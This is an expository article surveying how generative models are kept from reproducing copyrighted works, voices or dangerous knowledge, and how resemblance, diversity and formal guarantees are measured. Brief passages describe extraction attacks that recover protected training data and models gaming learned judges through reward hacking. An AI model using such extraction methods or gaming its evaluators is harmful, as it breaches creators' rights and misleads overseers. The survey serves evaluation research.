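# What generative models lose when they are trained to avoid resembling known sources

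## What it means to keep a generative model away from its sources

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large collection of existing examples. Chatbots, image generators and song generators such as Suno all contain one. Developers often want such a model to avoid resembling particular examples, such as a copyrighted song, the voice of a person who never agreed to imitation, or a paper explaining how to build a weapon. Sometimes the law requires this, and sometimes the concern is misuse. Avoiding these examples also makes the model worse at producing permitted outputs that resemble them, because it relies on the same training to produce both.

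### How the models work

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution, which gives every possible output a probability, together with a way of drawing outputs at those odds. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, separates the unknown distribution that human writing follows, the list of training texts, and the model that lies between them. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes to raise the probability of the training texts. The list itself would be useless as a generator because it gives probability zero to any text that is not on it. A longer list would not help much, since a typical vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens.

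The model goes beyond the list by treating similar contexts in similar ways. It turns each stretch of text into a long row of numbers, called an embedding. Contexts that tend to have similar continuations get embeddings that lie close together, so what the model learns about one context carries over to others that were not in its training data. Images, voices and songs have embeddings too, and people use them to check by computer whether two things are alike.

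A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities, and a dart thrown at it blindly. The token whose piece the dart hits joins the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. A token with probability 0.45 wins 45% of the throws. Always taking the longest piece would make the prose flat and repetitive, which is why chatbots keep the dart. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

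P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Image generators are usually diffusion models, which work on the whole picture at once. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two processes, one that gradually turns data into noise and one that turns noise back into data. Aboulalaâ's example starts from 500 photographs of cats. Training adds random noise to them in small steps until no trace of the cats remains, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise that was not made from a photograph and applies the learned steps, perhaps a thousand of them. If the network also receives a caption at each step, the result is a text-to-image system.

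Music can be generated by a language model or by diffusion. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) calculate in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that the language model in MusicGen, an open music generator, must produce 6,000 tokens for a thirty-second clip, because each second of audio is described by 50 frames of four tokens. Other music systems run diffusion on a compressed version of the recording. Diffusion systems commonly have a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, and turning it up makes the outputs less diverse, even when no outputs have been forbidden.

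### Memorisation

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training example closely, as opposed to drawing on what many examples share. For a language model, the product above gives a way to measure it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give a model 50 tokens from a book and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. For most text, this probability is close to zero. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, the probability of producing all 50 would be about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand.

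In a test of 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised a few almost entirely, and the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel were enough to make it produce a nearly verbatim copy of the book. So it is wrong to say in general either that models are copying machines or that they hold only statistics, because memorisation depends on the model and the work.

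A sufficiently powerful diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images, as *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. Why, then, do diffusion models produce anything new? In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that part of the explanation is how long the models are trained. They trained image models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs, but copying began at about 300 steps per photograph. By that rule, a model trained on 1,000 faces draws good new faces between steps 100,000 and 300,000, and a larger set extends that period.

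Preventing memorisation therefore looks feasible in many settings. But it is not enough, because a model's output can resemble a source too closely even if the model never memorised that source, and sometimes even if it was never exposed to it.

### What counts as too close

The examples that a model must not resemble form its protected set. What "resemble" means depends on why someone wants the protection.

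US copyright law protects a work's expression but not its ideas or facts, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A new song may therefore treat the same heartbreak as an old one, provided it does not copy the old song's particular words and music. Courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", a judgment nobody has managed to reduce to a formula. The purpose of the copy also matters, since the law may allow a parody. Rights holders often want more protection than this. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, list both near-copies and imitation of a distinctive style among the risks that protection methods for image models try to control.

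A voice is different because a model can imitate it without reproducing any recording. According to *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), current speech systems can imitate a person from a three-second clip that the user supplies, even if the person never appears in the training data. The output can contain entirely new words and still come too close to the speaker's identity. Kim and colleagues also require the substitute voice to vary from one attempt to the next. If the model only shifted a protected voice to another pitch, anyone could shift it back.

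When a document explains how to make a weapon, the model must be kept from the usable knowledge in it, whatever the wording or author, because a paraphrase is as dangerous as the original if a reader can act on it. Such knowledge has no clear boundary. For example, Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that lacked high-school chemistry. Users can also supply the dangerous recipe themselves and ask the model to explain the step they do not understand.

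### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can act on the training data, the weights, the generation process, or the finished output. Each choice requires different information about the protected set.

Data filtering removes chosen material before training begins. The developer has to find every protected item along with its copies and near-copies, and Shi and colleagues note that this depends on an accurate search for similar items. Someone must also decide how far the protected set extends, such as whether a filter for Spiderman should remove photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Researchers often call retraining from scratch on cleaned data the "gold standard" of removal. Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because the method guarantees only that certain files had no influence on the weights, and doesn't limit what the model can work out from the files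 that remain. The method also does very little to prevent voice imitation, since the user provides the voice.

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model, through further training or direct editing. It usually requires a forget set of examples that the model should lose and a retain set on which it should perform as well as before. Kim and colleagues, for instance, train a speech model to produce a random voice when given a protected speaker's clip, while continuing its ordinary training on other speakers. Concept erasure applies unlearning to a named thing, style or person in an image model. The retain set matters because the weights don't store each song or face separately, so a change aimed at one can disturb others.

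Steering alters the generation process step by step without changing the model's weights. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) assumes that an image model has already memorised some pictures. Its method pushes generation away from the memorised direction and towards a safe target. Steering requires the protected examples, or something computed from them, to be available while the model runs. The system in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) needs one recorded utterance from each person who opts out. It compares the model's internal activity for that voice with an average over other speakers and subtracts much of what sets the voice apart. For ten speakers absent from the model's training data, the similarity between the generated and the real voice fell from 0.668 to 0.488, so the imitation was weaker but still present.

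An output filter inspects the finished text, image or recording and withholds it if it too closely resembles a known source. The filter must recognise what it blocks, so one that blocks pictures of Spiderman has probably learned from them. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer may therefore remove the character from the model but still keep him in the system around it. A filter also protects only the service that runs it, so anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can use them without it.

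### What a constraint removes

A model's range is the variety of acceptable outputs it can produce, together with the tasks it can do. Suppose a developer wants an image model to stop drawing Mickey Mouse. The intended loss is the pictures of Mickey. Collateral loss occurs if the model can also no longer draw other cartoon mice, or a parody the law would allow. Displacement occurs if pictures of Mickey reappear by a route the constraint does not cover.

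CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The collection contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it did include people's own photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears. When Bogen and colleagues typed his name, the model drew a recognisable Mickey.

A constraint defined by examples is useful only if it generalises to what the examples represent. Applied literally, a protected set covers only its own entries, just as a generator that is only a list of training texts can produce only those texts. A protected passage with one word changed would no longer be covered. A person who objects to being imitated cares about every sentence the model could generate in their voice, but the developer may have only one recording of them.

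An obvious way to keep a model away from its sources is to forbid anything whose embedding is close to that of a protected example. But Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that a score computed from an embedding inherits the distinctions the embedding learned to make. An embedding that mainly separates genres might place two unrelated ballads close together and miss a melody moved from folk to techno. It is also hard to decide how much to forbid. Bogen and colleagues imagine removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form. That might well remove Spiderman, but also most of what people want to draw.

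An experiment on such a constraint should therefore answer three questions:

- Does the model also avoid variants of the protected material that were not among the examples?
- Do harmless neighbours keep their quality and variety?
- Does the forbidden material return in another form?

The answers depend on scores for resemblance and diversity, except in the few cases where a mathematical guarantee is available. A model that produced nothing would do perfectly on avoidance and return, so those results mean little until someone has checked the neighbours. Return is also easy to overlook. Many tests of whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Bogen and colleagues object that this format does not cover the open-ended case in which a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt and the model reasons from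 them.

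## How resemblance and lost range are measured

A test of a constraint has to measure how closely the outputs resemble the protected set and how much of the model's range remains. No single score measures either one well, and the choice of score can determine the result. In one comparison of methods for detecting copied music, described below, one method found 29 of 32 copies and another found one.

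### Copied text

The simplest measure of copying in text is the longest run of consecutive words that an output shares with a source. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) uses it as a worst-case indicator, because a very long run means the model has reproduced a passage, while a short one is usually a stock phrase. The longest run doesn't measure how much of the whole output is copied, so the paper also reports the percentage of characters in matches of at least 25 characters.

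A model can pass both tests by changing a few words. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of every continuation within a few edits of the real one. They count edits by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two texts differ, or by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. An extra word near the start of a passage shifts every later word by one place, so the Hamming distance becomes large while the Levenshtein distance stays small.

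Exact matching misses copies that differ only slightly from the source. For a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation, but a 36% chance of producing either that or one of two slight variations. For OLMo 2 32B, exact matching counted 1.42% of Wikipedia passages as extractable, and near-verbatim matching counted 2.57%. In some cases, the probability of extraction rose from zero under exact matching to more than 0.85 under near-verbatim matching. Those cases matter most when testing a constraint, because a model trained never to copy a passage exactly might learn to change one word of it.

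Measuring near-verbatim copying can take a lot of computation. More than a trillion continuations differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places, too many to check individually. Random sampling would take about 100,000 attempts per passage to measure a probability of one in a thousand reliably. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, which takes about as much computation as 20 random samples and gives a lower bound on the true probability.

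Other scores count shared words or short word sequences (n-grams), wherever they occur. ROUGE-1 is the share of the source's words that also appear in the output, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today". They share two of the source's five words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.4, while ROUGE-2 is zero and ROUGE-L is about 0.44. "The weather is hot today" would get 0.8 on ROUGE-1 although it means the opposite. Word overlap is therefore a reasonable check for copied expression but a poor one for dangerous knowledge, which can be conveyed in different words.

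Because any two English texts share some phrases, zero overlap is the wrong target. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, test for copying from 16 copyrighted novels with six measures, including ROUGE and the longest shared run. They compare the treated model with the original, "risky" model and with a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. For each measure m they compute

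(m_risky − m) / (m_risky − m_safe)

If the longest shared run averaged 40 words for the original model, 4 for the safe one and 22 under the constraint, the constraint would close half the gap between the two models.

### Copied images

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, use three common image scores.

CLIP is a model trained on pictures and their captions, and its embeddings place pictures with similar subjects and styles close together. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Two unrelated paintings of a harbour at dusk can score highly, and copying a detail into the corner of a new scene may barely change the score.

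SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching places in two pictures. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical pictures. It finds near-exact copies well but can miss copies that are mirrored or shifted sideways.

LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, and a lower score means they are more alike. It tolerates small alterations better than SSIM does but still depends on layout.

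The result of a comparison depends heavily on how the images are represented. Mukherjee and Chang tried to tell handwritten fours from nines statistically, using ten images of each. Comparing raw pixels worked in 37% of trials, while comparing embeddings from a network trained to recognise digits worked in all of them. Watermarks laid over the digits hardly changed these embeddings. That helps if the watermark is irrelevant, but it would be a serious flaw if a model had copied the watermark.

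A score also needs a threshold. How similar is too similar? Mukherjee and Chang answer with a nearest-neighbour audit, which uses human art as the standard:

1. For each human work, find the most similar other human work in the same style and record the score.
2. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores.
3. For each generated image, find the most similar human work, and flag the image if the pair is more alike than the threshold allows.

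The test used 2,500 images from each of two generators, Stable Diffusion and the older Latent Diffusion, and 2,500 human works. If the generated images resembled the human works only as much as independent artists' works resemble each other, each score should flag about 25 images per generator by chance. CLIP flagged none. SSIM flagged one image from Latent Diffusion and LPIPS flagged six, and all seven showed quite different subjects from the paintings they matched.

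This is only limited evidence against widespread copying, because the human works stand in for training data that Mukherjee and Chang could not inspect. The audit would miss a copy of any picture outside those 2,500. The flags also fall far below the number expected by chance, probably because the generated images differ from human art as a group. In a separate test of whole collections, Mukherjee and Chang found that Stable Diffusion's images were almost as far from human works in the same style as Art Nouveau is from Japanese woodblock prints, even though people can tell AI art from human art only about 58% of the time. A partial copy could therefore be unusually close to its source for a generated image and still not reach a threshold based on human artists' work.

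The audit also depends on which human works go into it. A collection with several versions of the same print would raise the threshold, and more copying would pass. For style, *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) uses a more specific human baseline, the real artist most similar to a given artist. It checks whether a style detector would flag that person's work as an imitation. The detector did so for only three artists, and even then it had higher confidence in the generated images it flagged, so those images came closer to the artist's style than the most similar human's work did.

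### Copied music and voices

A mel-spectrogram is a chart of a sound's energy over time, divided into frequency bands that roughly follow how people hear pitch. Comparing two charts directly shows whether the sounds match in timing and pitch. The main alternative is to compare embeddings, often from CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP trained on sounds and their descriptions.

In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on a diffusion model for everyday sounds. They trained the model on 5,000 clips, generated a new clip from each training caption, and set the thresholds so that each method flagged 178 clips. Manual checking confirmed 31 copies among the clips flagged by the spectrogram method and 28 among those flagged by CLAP. Only two copies appeared in both groups, so either method alone would have missed about half of what the two found together.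 The methods also made different kinds of mistakes. In a larger version of the experiment, the spectrogram method matched a generated sneeze with a burp that occurred at the same point in its clip, and CLAP matched a snore with a different snore.

Some sounds resemble almost everything, which makes their similarity scores misleadingly high. Bralios and colleagues correct for this by subtracting half of a clip's average similarity to its five closest matches in an unrelated collection.

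In *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024) pasted between 1.5 and 15 seconds of one song into a 30-second clip of another song from the same genre. Average CLAP similarity rose detectably with 1.5 seconds of copied music. The average for a score designed to recognise cover versions rose detectably with 1.5 or 3 seconds, depending on the genre. These are averages over thousands of pairs, so they don't show whether either score can identify an individual song that contains a copy.

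In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) attempted that harder task with a generator that produces separate instrument parts. Four search methods flagged 171 parts between them, and three listeners confirmed 32 as copies. Of those 32, musicDNA, a detector that compares compositions, found 29, while CLAP found one. Nearly everything CLAP flagged was an unrelated part with a similar timbre (the characteristic sound of an instrument).

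There are reasons to discount musicDNA's lead. Kim and colleagues built the detector and did the listening themselves, and they could not count copies that every search method missed. Half of musicDNA's flags were false alarms. Of the 32 copies, 31 matched a training recording that duplicated the prompt, so the generator may have been following its prompt rather than reproducing a memorised recording. None of the 32 was a melody moved to different instruments, which a constraint on songs would need to cover. Even so, the result for CLAP counts against trying to protect songs by keeping outputs away from them in CLAP's embedding space.

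Similarity scores are harder to interpret when a model's outputs are all alike. Kim and colleagues measured how closely their generator and a rival, ACE-Step, followed the style of a reference recording. On one collection ACE-Step scored higher, 0.65 against 0.58, but it also scored higher against references chosen at random, 0.26 against 0.12, because its outputs resembled one another. Once they subtracted the random scores, their own generator was ahead. A constraint that narrows a model's range could similarly shift its similarity to protected songs without any change in copying. Batlle-Roca and colleagues recommend a control group of related songs that the model never saw, which would expose such a shift.

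The usual score for voices is speaker similarity (SIM), the cosine similarity between two embeddings from a network trained to tell speakers apart. SIM can compare recordings in which people speak different words. Interpreting it requires typical scores for two recordings of the same person and for recordings of two different people. The fall to 0.488 in the opt-out experiment by Lee and colleagues would be a large success if different people typically scored 0.5, but a modest one if they scored 0.1. SIM can also fall because the speech has become garbled, so a test should check that listeners can still understand it. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* adds a score, spk-ZRF, that measures how unpredictable the replacement voice is.

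None of these scores shows why two works are alike, and works can be alike without one relying on the other. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the US Supreme Court's example of two poets who write the same poem without knowing of each other.

### Variety among the outputs

Suppose an image model produces ten kinds of picture, each with probability 1/10, and a developer forbids one kind. The entropy of the outputs, in bits, is

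H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of kind i. The effective number of kinds is 2 to the power of H. This is the number of equally likely kinds that would have the same entropy, so for the original model it is 10. If the constraint removes the forbidden kind and nothing else, nine kinds remain with probability 1/9 each, and the effective number is 9.

If the constraint also wrongly blocks half of a neighbouring kind, eight kinds each have a probability of 1/8.5, or 11.8%, and the half-blocked kind has 5.9%. The entropy is 3.146 bits, and the effective number of kinds is about 8.85. The fall from 10 to 9 is the intended loss, and the further fall to 8.85 is collateral loss.

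| What the constraint does | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Removes the forbidden kind | 9 |
| Removes the forbidden kind and half of a neighbour | 8.85 |
| Replaces every forbidden picture with one neighbouring kind | 8.71 |
| Removes the forbidden kind and a whole neighbour | 8 |

The effective number falls by only 0.15 when half of a kind is lost, but by 1 when all of it is lost. It can also fall when no allowed picture has disappeared. Replacing every forbidden picture with the same neighbour makes that neighbour twice as common as the other kinds and gives a score of 8.71, which is lower than the score for blocking half of a neighbour. It therefore makes sense to report how often each kind appears as well as the effective number. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) uses a real version of this set-up, removing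 one class at a time from generators trained on ten digits or ten types of object. It assesses safety, the balance among the remaining classes and image quality separately.

The Vendi score extends the idea to outputs that do not fall into distinct kinds, as most do not. It is calculated from a table of the similarities between every pair of outputs, with each entry divided by the number of outputs, N. The table's eigenvalues describe how widely the outputs spread across different directions in the embedding. They add up to one and are treated as probabilities, and the score is their entropy converted to an effective number as before. For two images with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the Vendi score is about 1.38. Two identical images would score 1 and two entirely dissimilar ones would score 2.

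Farnia, Goli and Gohari (2026), in *Imaginative Generative AI*, point out that the Vendi score needs no reference collection but depends on the embedding, which determines what differences count. If the embedding doesn't capture melody, a model that has lost most of its melodies can still score as high as before. They also cite earlier work in which generators produced less varied output than real data even before they were constrained. The fair baseline for a constrained model is therefore the same model before the constraint, given the same prompts. Because the score doesn't measure quality, a model can also raise it by producing strange, unwanted pictures.

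A cruder option is the average similarity between pairs of outputs. In the ten-kinds example, the chance that two random outputs are of the same kind is 0.100 at first, 0.111 after the intended loss and 0.114 after the collateral loss as well. The last increase would be easy to miss. For text, *EDITORS Know Your Style!* reports Self-BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words each output shares with the model's other outputs. A high value means the model keeps using the same templates. Like ROUGE, Self-BLEU compares only wording, so fifty paraphrases of one idea can look varied.

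### Comparison with real examples

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better. It computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ (a description of the spread) of each set's embeddings:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

If the embedding had only one number, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, FID would reduce to (μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)². This adds errors in the mean to errors in the spread, so a model can reduce its FID by becoming less varied.

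For example, suppose that a feature of real pictures follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator's pictures follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.6. The FID is 0.36. A constraint then blocks every picture with a value above 1.6. This removes 16% of the generator's outputs, and it can no longer produce anything like the top 5% of real pictures. But the mean of the remaining outputs falls to 0.31 and their standard deviation to 0.79, so the FID improves to 0.14 even though the model has lost range.

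FID can reveal very little about variety. If the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator that produces only −1 and 1, equally often, matches both and gets a perfect FID of 0.

FID also penalises the intended loss if the real collection includes the forbidden kind. Mukherjee and Chang call FID uncalibrated because nothing in the theory determines whether a difference of ten points is important. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that results from the audio version, the Fréchet audio distance, depend on the embedding, the reference collection and the number of clips. The audio version is also no use for detecting copies. In the planted-copy experiment, it scored untouched songs as closer to the references than songs that contained pieces of those references.

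Precision measures quality as the share of generated images that fall in the region of the embedding occupied by real ones. Recall measures coverage as the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. A common way to draw these regions is to surround each image with a ball that reaches to one of its nearest neighbours. In the ten-kinds example, removing the forbidden kind leaves precision at 100% and reduces recall to 90%, unless the tester also removes that kind from the real collection. Recall measures whether a kind is present and largely ignores how common it is, so a constraint could make a neighbouring kind ten times rarer without changing recall.

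### Neighbours and tasks

The most direct way to look for collateral loss is to prompt a model for the content most likely to be affected. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) studied methods that remove unsafe content from image models. For each of seven unsafe categories, such as violence, they had a chatbot list ten harmless phrases with related wording. They then measured how far the methods moved each phrase's embedding towards that of an empty prompt, which gives the image model no guidance. Some moved up to 32% closer.

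The edits also damaged the images. After a model was edited to avoid violence, a prompt for a chef slicing meat produced images with neither the knife nor the meat. Vice and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which leaves the model unedited, and many of their phrases were figures of speech, such as "burning desire", that image models may handle badly anyway. But the chef example is hard to dismiss, and an average over thousands of ordinary prompts would probably not have revealed it. Other researchers have built benchmarks to test erasure methods for such side effects.

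Averages create the same problem for language models. Suppose a benchmark covers fifty school and university subjects equally, and unlearning a set of dangerous biology papers reduces the virology score by 30 percentage points. The overall score falls by only 0.6 points, which might look like noise. Task benchmarks also measure little of a model's variety, because a model can answer every question correctly and still write the same story every time it is asked for one.

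### What a sound report contains

Almost every method has a setting for the strength of the constraint, and a stronger setting usually removes more of both the protected material and the model's range. Results at a single setting are therefore hard to compare. To compare methods, He and colleagues vary the strength and plot copying against text quality, which shows how much quality each method retains at the same level of copying. For a constraint on songs or pictures, the quality axis should measure range as well as quality. One method is clearly better than another only if its curve is better at every level of copying that a developer would accept.

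Evaluations should separately report results, including the worst ones, for harmless subjects similar to what the model was trained to avoid, alongside the unconstrained model's results. If the trained model fails to draw a chef's knife, for example, readers can then see whether the unconstrained model could draw one.

The evaluation should also include variants of the protected material that the developer did not use to build the constraint. For a song, these might be versions in another key, at another speed or on other instruments. For a speaker, they would be new recordings, and for a dangerous document, paraphrases and translations. It is best to set these aside before training, to avoid the temptation to keep adjusting the method until it passes.

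At least one evaluation score should not have been used in training. A model trained to reduce its CLAP similarity to protected songs could change the instruments but keep the tunes, and its CLAP scores would still indicate excellent avoidance. Modrzejewski and colleagues likewise argue that once an automatic judge of musical quality has been used as a training reward, a higher score from it is no longer independent evidence of improvement. They describe accompaniment models that learned to earn reward with repetitive music, and quality judges that learned to favour pop. A constraint tuned against such a judge could reduce a model's range while appearing to improve its music.

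Human raters should compare a sample of the outputs with the protected works and with unrelated works, without knowing which is which. They should also judge the quality of harmless outputs from before and after the constraint. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend presenting items in random order, collecting several judgments of each, and reporting who the raters were and whether any of them wrote the paper. They also ask for an interval around the difference between systems. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the constraint did no harm, because the test may have been too small to detect it.

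## What has been proved about avoiding sources

Testing can't rule out copies that nobody thought to prompt for, so several groups have looked for proofs. Some prove an upper limit on how often a model copies, and others show what a model must give up to produce only permitted outputs. Every proof depends on assumptions about the training data, the user or the set of permitted outputs, and real systems often don't meet them.

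### Near access-freeness

In a US copyright case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues built a guarantee around access. For each protected work C, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C,

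p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

The number k is measured in bits. If k is 0, the two models are identical, and if k is 1, no output is more than twice as likely as it would be under the safe model. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, including all those a court would find too similar to C. If a safe model would produce something too similar to a song once in a billion attempts, a model with k = 10 does so at most about once in a million. The main attraction of the definition is that it doesn't require a formula for similarity.

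Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and train one model on each half. Whichever half contains a work, the other half's model is safe for it. The final model samples outputs in proportion to the smaller of the two probabilities:

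p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. No output is then more than 1/Z(x) times as likely as under either model, so k for that prompt is at most log₂(1/Z(x)).

Suppose there are only three possible outputs, and the first is a protected song that only model 1 had in its training data.

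| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected song | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
| Second song | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Third song | 0.1 | 0.3999 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Z is 0.4001, so k is about 1.32 bits. The protected song's probability falls from 60% to 0.025%, which is 2.5 times its probability under the model trained without it.

This protection reduces the model's range, because the formula suppresses anything learned from only one half of the data. Suppose the first half also contains the only recordings of a harmless regional folk style. Model 1 produces the style 5% of the time, and model 2 produces it once in 10,000 attempts. The combined model would produce it about once in 4,000 attempts, 200 times less often than model 1. The formula treats the folk style like the protected song because each is common in one model's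 output and almost absent from the other's.

Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on the overall damage. The combined model differs from each half's model by no more than those two models differ from each other. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities two models assign to the same set of outputs. If the halves' models are 1% apart, the combined model is within 1% of both, but that 1% could include every rare style in the collection. The limit also doesn't count what each half's model lost by training on only half the data.

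Duplicates make the trade-off worse. If both halves contain copies of a song, both models may produce it often, and the smaller probability will still be large. For works that appear in up to m training items, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks the work, and use the smallest of the m + 1 models' probabilities. A harmless style then stays common only if all m + 1 models learned it.

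Their experiments were small. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, until the copies made up about 2% of the training set. They then used a variant of the method that samples from a model trained on all the data and discards any output whose probability under that model is too far above its probability under at least one of the two models trained on half the data. This discarded 3.5% of the pictures, all near-copies of the two planted ones, and a sample of 2,000 pictures from the treated model contained no copies. But CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, all common, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to rare ones.

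In this experiment, k was about 501 bits, which allows a picture to be up to 2⁵⁰¹ times more likely than under the safe model. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce any particular picture, pixel for pixel, with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The limit is therefore meaningful for exact copies, but it may not be for near-copies, which are far more numerous.

### How a protected model can still copy

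Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that near access-free models can reproduce their training data word for word. In one of the paper's two constructions, the training method secretly builds a lookup table that maps the ideas in each work to the work itself. In the example above, suppose a user describes the theme of the protected song without quoting it. Model 1 finds the description in its table and returns the song with probability 1. Model 2 has no such entry and behaves as before.

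The smaller probabilities are now 0.0001 for the song and zero for everything else. Dividing by their sum gives the song a probability of 1. The guarantee still holds, but k for this prompt has risen to 13.3 bits. Since 2¹³·³ × 0.0001 is about 1, the guarantee allows the model to copy the song every time. The user has done nothing wrong, since copyright does not protect ideas. In Cohen's example, a one-sentence summary of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by Dr. Seuss is enough to retrieve the whole book.

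Cohen's other construction shows that requiring the same small k for every prompt does not prevent leaks, because a model can spread a leak over many prompts. The construction treats the training data as a string of zeros and ones. When a user asks for position j, the model answers with a coin toss slightly biased toward the digit at that position. With k = 0.1, the correct digit comes up 53.6% of the time. A safe model that tosses a fair coin gives the correct digit 50% of the time, so the ratio is within the permitted factor of 2⁰·¹. But a user who asks 5,000 times and takes the majority answer has a more than 99.99% chance of getting the digit right. Repeating this for every position recovers the entire training set.

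Both models are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. The evidence from ordinary models is mixed but not reassuring. Cohen reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model protected with a version of the discarding method. They prompted the model repeatedly and kept the output closest to a protected picture. This raised the chance of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64% when they used the picture's original caption as the prompt, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when they used prompts optimised for copying. The version they tested discarded a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed k, so the original theorem may not apply to it.

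In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and protected both with the same discarding method. They tried to identify which items had been in the training data and to reconstruct them. Discarding a larger share of outputs barely reduced the success of either attack. Identifying training items is a harsh test, because Vyas and colleagues never promised to hide what a model contains. The reconstructions matter more, because they test whether protected material can still be recovered.

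The legal reasoning is also in doubt. Cohen cites an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees and concludes that any legal value must come from making similar outputs rare.

Near access-freeness also does not cover material that the user supplies. If a prompt contains a protected text and asks the model to print it, the safe model would print it too, so printing it satisfies the guarantee. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare the model to a word processor. The same reasoning would permit a speech model to imitate any voice from a clip in the prompt, and a chatbot to explain a dangerous recipe that a user pasted in.

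### Clean rooms and differential privacy

Cohen's replacement takes its name from a practice in engineering. To make a compatible product without copying, a company gives the specifications to a team that never sees the original product. Any similarity between the two products is then a coincidence or follows from the specifications.

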